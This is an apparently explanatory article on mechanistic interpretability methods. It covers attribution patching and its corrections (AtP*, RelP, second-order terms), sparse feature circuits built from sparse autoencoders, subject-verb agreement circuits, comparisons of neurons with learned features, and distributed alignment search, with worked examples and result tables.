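Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the $\min(a, 1)$ example, this shortcut gives −1.5, which is wrong but much better than 0.

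Exact patching scores don't always produce the best circuit either. On IOI, circuits built from them soon exceeded 0.8 faithfulness, while circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off around 0.6. But on the task of naming a word's category, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit and exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have achieved this by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Exact patching also scores each connection separately, so the connections with the highest scores may not form the best combination.

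Researchers still use EAP-IG on newer models. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used it in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* to study how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns after prompts such as "The victim was examined by the". Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its connections to reach 85% faithfulness, while GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%. Circuits from three different samples of prompts overlapped by 80% to 100%. However, Maxime Méloux and colleagues have found instability in EAP-IG when prompts or settings change.

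### Effects that cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component that affects the output through two opposing routes, because a modest error on one route can hide the net effect. Suppose corrupting a component lowers the logit difference by 10 directly but raises it by 9 through later layers. The true effect is −1. If the gradient overstates the second route by about 11%, the two estimates cancel and the component appears to do nothing.

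Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, addresses both saturation and cancellation. For saturation, it recalculates attention weights exactly when a patch changes a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. An attention head computes these weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the positions it can attend to. Recalculating them for all queries and keys together adds less compute than two forward passes.

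AtP\* reduces cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If only one of two opposing routes passes through the blocked layer, it no longer cancels the other in that estimate.

In Pythia 12B, many of the components that attribution patching had wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose patches changed attention substantially. Recalculating attention produced most of the improvement among attention components in the paper's example. Among MLP neurons, the paper highlights three large misses that the repeated backward passes corrected. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another explanation.

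"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" judges how well an estimate agrees with exact patching by counting the model runs needed to find the most important components when researchers check candidates in the estimated order. Attribution patching beat every alternative the paper tested, and AtP\* improved on it further.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

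Relevance patching (RelP) uses as much compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes this coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its parts by working backwards through the layers. RelP changes how the backward pass treats a few operations. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread, and common activation functions multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. RelP treats both the divisor and the factor as constants.

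The same trick works on the earlier example. At $a = 3$, $\min(a, 1)$ equals $a$ multiplied by $1/3$. Holding the $1/3$ constant gives an estimate of $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$, which is exactly right. But the trick can fail for other patches. If the patch lowered $a$ only from 3 to 1.5, the output would not change, yet the estimate would be −0.5.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The table gives the correlations for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

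| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was useless and RelP was nearly as good as exact patching. For attention outputs, RelP's gains were mostly small, and in GPT-2 Small it did slightly worse than attribution patching. In Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, RelP improved every score, but none exceeded 0.622. Researchers using RelP also have to choose suitable rules for each type of model, which ordinary gradients don't require.

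### Adding the curvature

A more direct repair is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the effect of a patch $\delta = a' - a$ as

$$\delta\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives and describes how the slope changes. The matrix itself would be enormous, but a second backward pass can compute $H\delta$ without constructing it. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered ($r = 0.04$), and corrections based on it made the estimates worse.

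One correction isn't always enough. For example, $\min(a, 1)$ has no curvature at $a = 3$, so the extra term would also be zero there. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
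|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked very well on IOI in Llama but barely helped on factual prompts, where the researchers corrupted the input by replacing one token with a random one. In Pythia 410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang did not compare their method with AtP\* or RelP.

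A large correction relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, head 11 of layer 4 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The warning score flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia 410M, the recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

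Both the warning score and the correction need the second-order term, which takes one forward and two backward passes for each component. Exact patching takes one forward pass per component, so for a short list of heads whose scores are in doubt, it seems to take less compute and be more accurate.

### Learning how to prune

All these methods start afresh for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, to produce a single pruning procedure for many behaviours. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small's connections to the 3,000 with the highest scores. A small neural network then repeatedly chooses to remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all of one component's outgoing connections, or stop. After each cut, GPT-2 small runs once with the removed connections patched. The reward is higher for smaller circuits and lower when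 faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained the network on twelve behaviours: four variants each of IOI, the task with years and Python documentation. Without further training, it produced circuits for seven new behaviours, including subject-verb agreement and simple logic puzzles. Six of the seven have known components, and their circuits contained most or all of these. Khadka measured faithfulness with the KL divergence. The circuit for choosing a pronoun that matches a name scored 0.997 with 628 connections, while the circuit for one type of logic puzzle scored only 0.826 with 1,175. Brief extra training on that puzzle raised faithfulness to 0.920 and cut the circuit to 290 connections.

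The learned procedure still produces larger circuits and uses more computation than a separate search for each behaviour. It also can't recover a connection that EAP-IG has discarded.

### Where exact patching still matters

Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradient estimates to decide which components to patch first. Researchers start with the largest estimate and work down, patching each component to measure its actual effect and discarding those that only looked important. Finding the top 50 components this way might take a few hundred runs instead of millions.

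Components that the estimates missed are harder to find, because they could be anywhere in the long remainder of the list. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components. If patching the groups has little effect, any single component in them is unlikely to have a large effect, and the results give a statistical limit on how large it could be. Guided-AP, a method from October 2026, instead uses a few exact measurements to learn the estimates' systematic errors and correct the other estimates.

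Exact patching is also necessary when the size of an effect matters, since estimates that correlate well with the true effects can still be consistently too large or too small. The final test of a circuit always requires running the model, because ablating everything outside the circuit changes thousands of activations together, and adding up separate estimates can't predict how those changes will interact. This test needs only one patched run per prompt, however many components it ablates.

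## How is a sparse feature circuit built?

A circuit of attention heads and neurons can be hard to understand even when exact patching confirms it, because one head or neuron often has several unrelated roles. A sparse feature circuit is made of smaller units called features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split each activation into features, estimates from gradients how much each feature affects a behaviour, and connects the important ones into a graph.

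### Why one neuron has several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, so the features' directions have to overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

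For example, two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $C = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose a later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and ignores negative results.

| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
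| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading is correct. When two are active, the layer still picks out the right features but at half strength, and when all three are active, the information is lost. The first neuron's value changes when any of the features is active, so a researcher who watched only that neuron would find that it responded to three features.

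A neuron can also have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron responds only to the first situation, the model's average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. They also trained models in ways that prevented superposition, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

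An attention head's output is a vector, so one head can carry many features. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, lists as an open question whether single features are also spread across several heads.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

An SAE is a small network that tries to recover the features' directions from a large sample of a model's activations. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, an SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as

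$$x = \underbrace{\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b}_{\hat{x}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of one feature. The number $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation on this input; it is never negative, and it is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is the same for every input. Together these make up the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the reconstruction misses.

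The SAE computes the feature activations in one step, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(x - b) + c)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrix $W$, the vectors $b$ and $c$, and the directions. Cunningham and colleagues train their SAEs to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large feature activations, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Researchers do not specify in advance which concepts the SAE's features should represent.

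The second term pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few features. Suppose $b$ is zero, the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The SAE could reconstruct the activation exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. The feature activations add up to 7 with the first two directions and 5 with the third, so the second term is smaller when the SAE uses the single feature.

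But the penalty also shrinks feature activations, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss in this example is lowest when the third feature's activation is 4.95 instead of 5, so even a perfect dictionary would leave a small error. Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features per input, and others learn a threshold for each feature.

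The dictionaries have many more features than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from an MLP layer with 512 neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues also patched features instead of whole components. They took pairs of IOI sentences that differed in the indirect object, and replaced the activations of selected residual stream features on one sentence with their activations on the other. They needed to patch fewer SAE features than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. They also traced a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis back to features in earlier layers. Marks and colleagues credit this example with inspiring their work.

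### From features to a circuit

Marks and colleagues first applied their method to Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and 512-dimensional activations. They trained one SAE for the embeddings and three for each layer, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE has 32,768 features, so the 19 SAEs have more than 600,000 in total.

The algorithm builds a circuit as follows:

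1. Insert the SAEs into the model by replacing each activation with the sum of its features, the constant vector and the error. This sum equals the original activation, so the model's output stays the same. But each feature activation and each error is now a separate quantity that a researcher can change. These quantities are the nodes.
2. Estimate each node's indirect effect on a chosen measure of the output.
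3. Average the estimates over many examples, and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect that passes along each connection between the remaining nodes, and keep the connections that exceed a second threshold.

Marks and colleagues illustrate step 2 with the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, and each unit raises $m$ by 0.5. Its indirect effect is 2, which favours "are". In practice, Marks and colleagues estimate the effects with integrated gradients, because ordinary attribution patching underestimated some effects in early layers.

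A feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, which removes most of the dictionary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which builds feature circuits the same way, found nonzero scores for between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example.

The weight of a connection from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ is the effect that $u$ has on the output by directly changing $d$. The calculation holds the nodes between them constant, and $u'$ is the earlier node's value on the second prompt:

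$$\text{weight}(u \to d) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{\text{direct}} \cdot (u' - u)$$

Suppose each unit of the plural-noun feature directly adds 0.25 to a later feature that promotes plural verbs, and each unit of the later feature adds 0.8 to $m$. The noun feature rises by 4, so the connection's weight is $0.8 \times 0.25 \times 4 = 0.8$.

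The algorithm combines examples differently depending on the data. If all the prompts follow one template, the third word always has the same role, so Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at the third and fifth words as two different nodes. Positions have no fixed meaning in ordinary text, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions in each example, then average over examples, and the feature appears in the circuit only once. A feature that helps at one position and hurts equally at another would disappear from the circuit because its effects cancel.

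### Why the errors stay in the graph

In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues report that the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. This is enough to make the model's predictions worse. Replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 21% to 44%.

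If researchers discarded the errors, any change in the output would combine the effect of the altered feature with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back for this reason. When only feature $i$ changes, from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the activation becomes

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,v_i$$

and everything else in it stays the same. The error has to remain at its original value during this step. Since $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, recalculating it from the original activation after changing the feature would exactly cancel the change. Keeping the error doesn't guarantee that the altered activation is one the model would ever produce by itself.

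Error nodes also show how much of a behaviour the features fail to explain. Each is a whole vector that nobody can interpret directly, and it may mix many concepts. Marks and colleagues noticed that errors generally accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and they suggested using this share to judge SAE quality.

### Testing the method on verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence, adapted from Finlayson and colleagues' data on subject-verb agreement. The prompts come in pairs, and the two in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

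| Sentence type | Example prompt | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do, does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

The researchers measured faithfulness on sentence pairs they had not used to find the circuit. They used mean ablation, with a separate average for each token position. Averaged across the four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed far more.

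These nodes include errors, and the circuits depend on some of them. Removing all the error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing only the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm, so the residual stream errors matter most. The errors alone couldn't perform the task, though. When the researchers ablated a few of the circuit's most important nodes but kept every error, the model could no longer choose the right verb.

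Scoring starts at layer 2, so the tests omit the first third of each circuit. Components in the first layers mostly process particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit. For example, a feature for "girls" doesn't help with a sentence about managers. Omitting these layers is therefore sensible, but the scores provide little evidence about the circuit's first steps, where the model begins to distinguish singular from plural nouns.

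The test also doesn't check the connections between nodes, because it ablates only the nodes themselves, so a set of nodes could score well even if some of the connections were wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that estimated connections only suggest which dependencies to test, and that establishing a circuit requires intervening on an earlier feature and measuring the effect on a later one.

### Agreement across a relative clause

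Marks and colleagues examined one circuit in detail. It covers prompts such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where the model must choose "has" to agree with "girl", or "have" if the prompt begins with "The girls". They labelled each feature by looking at the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes, then grouped features with similar roles. They had no such evidence for error nodes, so they labelled those by position in the graph where they could.

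The circuit has two pathways. Both begin at the subject, where features in the embeddings and early layers detect whether the noun is singular or plural. In the first pathway, these features promote matching verb forms regardless of where the verb will appear.

In the second pathway, other features detect the start and later the end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. At the last word of the clause or phrase, attention brings in the subject's grammatical number. Features in the last two layers then promote either singular or plural verbs. This lets the model choose a verb that agrees with "girls" even though the most recent noun is "teacher".

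This annotated circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand. The two pathways therefore describe only the strongest nodes, and most of the model's performance on these sentences depends on nodes outside the diagram. Circuits of similar size did much better on average across the four sentence types, so agreement across a relative clause seems harder to capture than the other types.

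The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with this one. The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause overlap with it less, although the simple circuit contains many of the same noun and verb features. In both of these sentence types, the verb comes directly after its subject. Marks and colleagues note that this pattern of overlap agrees with Finlayson and colleagues' results.

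The researchers repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. About 500 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on average. The annotated circuit for relative clauses has 223 nodes and also reaches only 0.21. This circuit resembles Pythia's, but includes features that track the number of a noun phrase. One of these features stays active throughout a plural noun phrase, except on singular nouns inside it.

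In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied the same task with new SAEs for Pythia-70M. One attention feature in the fifth layer contributed to plural verbs only when other words came between the subject and the verb, which supports the idea of a separate pathway for these sentences. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. Features for singular nouns and verbs were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, and they found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

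They also criticise common ways of measuring these effects. Comparing only "is" with "are" can pick out features for the present progressive ("is walking") as well as features for number, so they measured many verb pairs together. Using a single pair of sentences can also mislead, as with one feature that seemed to mean "plural" but mainly responded to plural nouns for people, such as "children". They reject gradients as a substitute for full-sized patches, whereas Marks and colleagues found that their gradient-based estimates generally matched exact patching on 30 prompts.

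### Circuits for behaviours that nobody chose

Verb agreement comes with ready-made pairs of prompts, but most text doesn't. For a single prompt, Marks and colleagues set each node $a$ to zero instead and estimate

$$m(x \mid do(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

A value of zero means that an SAE feature is absent, whereas zero is an arbitrary value for a neuron. A circuit found by setting features to zero includes anything that helps the model predict the next token, such as features that make it expect a verb at all, while a circuit found from paired prompts contains only what distinguishes one prompt from the other.

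This version of the algorithm let the researchers search for circuits without choosing the behaviours in advance. They started with a large collection of text and kept the tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly with a probability above about 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment. They excluded tokens that the model could have predicted by copying a pair of tokens from earlier in the text.

Next, they grouped the remaining examples by what happened inside the model. In one version, they calculated each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. They compressed these gradients to 30,000 dimensions and clustered 100,000 examples. Other versions used activations or the estimated effects of features, with 8,192 examples. Finally, they computed a circuit for each cluster, using the negative log probability of the correct token as the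 measure. This produced thousands of circuits.

Some clusters correspond to recognisable behaviours, and the circuit for one behaviour can contain more than one mechanism. In one cluster, the model continues a numbered sequence, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit combines general features that move from any number or letter to the next with much narrower ones that detect a repeated label and copy the number that followed it last time. In another cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One group of features responds to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and another responds to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to".

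These are selected examples. Marks and colleagues say that evaluating the clusters and circuits is an important open problem, and they published the full collection without labels for the circuits. So it isn't known how many clusters represent a single behaviour or how many circuits are faithful. The search also can't find the mechanisms behind the model's mistakes, because it kept only correct and confident predictions.

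### Larger models and harder tasks

When the Gemma Scope SAEs came out in 2024, their developers listed finding a practical way to extend feature circuits to larger models as an open problem. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Gemma 1 2B with a harder task, in which the model had to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the correct answer is "slow".

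The original algorithm needed changes to work on this task. Kharlapenko and colleagues grouped token positions by their role, such as input word, arrow or output word, and gave each feature one node per role. They also measured the model's predictions for every pair except the first. When they measured only the last pair, features that copy from earlier text obscured the ones that perform the task.

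The circuits contain two main kinds of feature. Task-detection features are active almost entirely on output words, where the prompt has just shown an example of the task. Task-execution features are active mostly on the arrows, just before the model has to answer. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the link between them by ablating detection features and measuring the execution features, a direct test that the agreement experiments lack. For most tasks, the matching execution features became much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, including naming a person's profession.

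Faithfulness was harder to achieve, averaging 0.6 for circuits of 500 nodes. The researchers had to ablate several hundred features to disable a task. They searched only the last 8 of the model's 18 layers, partly because the gradient estimates were worse in earlier layers. The circuits therefore leave out more than half of the model's layers, compared with a third in the tests on Pythia-70M.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large dictionaries make searches based on interventions impractical, and instead uses sparse regression to find the dependencies between features. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observe that many researchers were using SAEs but few were assembling the features into circuits, because the tools were complex and didn't work well together.

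Hanna and colleagues' library finds circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. It needs only one prompt, with no dataset or hand-made measure of success. It builds its graphs from transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes, instead of the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used. Hanna and colleagues chose transcoders because they allow more accurate weights for the connections between features.

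## Are learned features better units than neurons?

Researchers have to train a dictionary of features for every layer, and these features only approximate the model's activations. Neurons are already part of the model and leave no reconstruction error, so features are worth training only if they explain the model's behaviour better than neurons do. Early comparisons strongly favoured features, but more recent ones are much closer, partly because researchers now use a different set of neurons.

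### The case for features

Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons, some from circuits and some picked at random. The crowdworkers rated features significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from circuits more interpretable than random ones.

Feature circuits were also much smaller than neuron circuits. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb form, but ablating neurons had the same effect only when hundreds were removed.

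These counts favour features because they treat an SAE's error, a vector of 512 numbers in this model, as one node, the same as a single neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

### Neurons before the last matrix

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, including the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for looking one step earlier, at the vector $h$ that the MLP's nonlinear function produces. The MLP's last matrix, the down-projection, then turns $h$ into the output $m$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ has 14,336 entries and $m$ has 4,096, so each entry of $m$ is a mixture of many entries of $h$.

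The entries of $h$ are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same input is $(1.41, 0)$. ReLU leaves that unchanged, so rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. The choice of axes therefore affects what the MLP computes, which makes concepts more likely to line up with them during training. Such axes are called a privileged basis. The output $m$ has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

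Arora and colleagues tested both kinds of neuron on the agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues, but in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made from entries of $h$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from entries of $m$. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller when the researchers scored nodes with integrated gradients, but switching to RelP, the estimator with a modified backward pass, closed that gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so they could do the task almost alone and the model could barely do it without them. The SAE circuits could include error nodes, so the comparison was not biased against them.

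The hundredfold reduction also appeared in Gemma 2 2B. Neurons performed nearly as well as SAEs in both that model and Gemma 2 9B, and a dictionary of 65,000 features did little better than one of 16,000.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The researchers examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task. But another in layer 30 had positive values on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. These circuits also contain no attention heads, so they don't show how information about the subject reaches the verb.

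### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

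| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The groups match the ones that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with learned features.

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by multiplying the activations in each by a number between −4 and 4. For five groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggests. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named a different state's capital. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. Its neurons may respond to the word "state" without contributing much to the answer, or other neurons may compensate for them, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

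A single neuron could also have a large effect. The researchers took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution score and scaled it by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. They could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

This is good evidence that some individual neurons have interpretable effects, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is interpretable, since the 23 neurons are a hand-picked 9% of it. The descriptions can also fail to show what a neuron does. On addition problems, Arora and colleagues found neurons that contributed to the answer only when the sum ended in a particular digit. One of these neurons contributed to sums ending in 7, but its description was about years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents and history.

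### Features that are neurons already

Neurons and learned features may give similar circuits because many learned features are copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. Neuron features made up about half of the active features in late layers.

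Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the only ones with a stable counterpart in the MLP, since the others tend to change when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Their figures support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 78% of the features that reappeared after retraining were neuron features. In one with a million features, the share was 48%, so about half of the stable features were not neuron features.

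The examples that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature. When the examples covered the full range of activity, coherence fell noticeably more for neurons than for features. A researcher who reads only the top examples will therefore overestimate how coherent a neuron is.

Features were clearly better at representing narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each unit most strongly. The feature was responding to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons' detection scores averaged 0.988, where 1 is perfect, which shows that a unit can detect a concept almost perfectly in a test without representing it.

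### Searching for one variable

An SAE's features are the same whatever behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, instead searches for the directions that represent one chosen variable. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm the model might be using, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one.

Take 17 + 25, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 42, and 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If the algorithm works on the first sum but takes its carry from the second, it gives 32. DAS tries to produce the same error in the language model. It runs both sums, then changes the first sum's activation $h_1$ using the second sum's activation $h_2$:

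$$h' = h_1 + \sum_i \big(r_i\cdot(h_2 - h_1)\big)\,r_i$$

The $r_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The new activation matches the second sum's activation along these directions and the first sum's in directions perpendicular to all of them. For example, with $h_1 = (1, 2)$, $h_2 = (3, 0)$ and a single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the result is $(0.76, 1.68)$. Training adjusts the directions until such swaps make the model give the algorithm's answers on many pairs of sums.

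Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other methods in the causal-variable part of their MIB benchmark. For neurons and SAE features, they trained a mask that selects which units to swap. They also tried swapping the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
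|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right option, science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| The carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS has an advantage because it trains directly on the quantity the benchmark measures and can use any direction, while a mask can only select existing units. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS scored highest, and they treat its performance as an upper limit for methods that learn features without supervision. Its lead over neurons suggests that many variables lie along directions that combine several neurons.

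The SAE result is more surprising, because SAE features failed to beat even the kind of neuron that Arora and colleagues consider a poor choice. Most of the "neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. But a mask can select many coordinates at once, so the result doesn't mean that any one coordinate stands for a continent or a position.

No method did well on the carry variable, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores were no better than chance. The models may not use such a variable, or they may represent it in a way that no set of fixed directions can capture.

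### What dictionaries offer and what they lose

DAS can only find a variable that somebody has already thought of, and it needs examples of how the answer should change. An SAE needs neither, so researchers can find mechanisms they did not expect by inspecting its features. SAEs do worse than DAS on variables chosen in advance, but that is not a reason to avoid using them to look for unexpected mechanisms.

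Poor results may also come from poor SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions to check which ones SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as seems true of real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none. An SAE's design can therefore greatly affect how many true features it recovers, and reconstruction accuracy is a poor indicator of that number.

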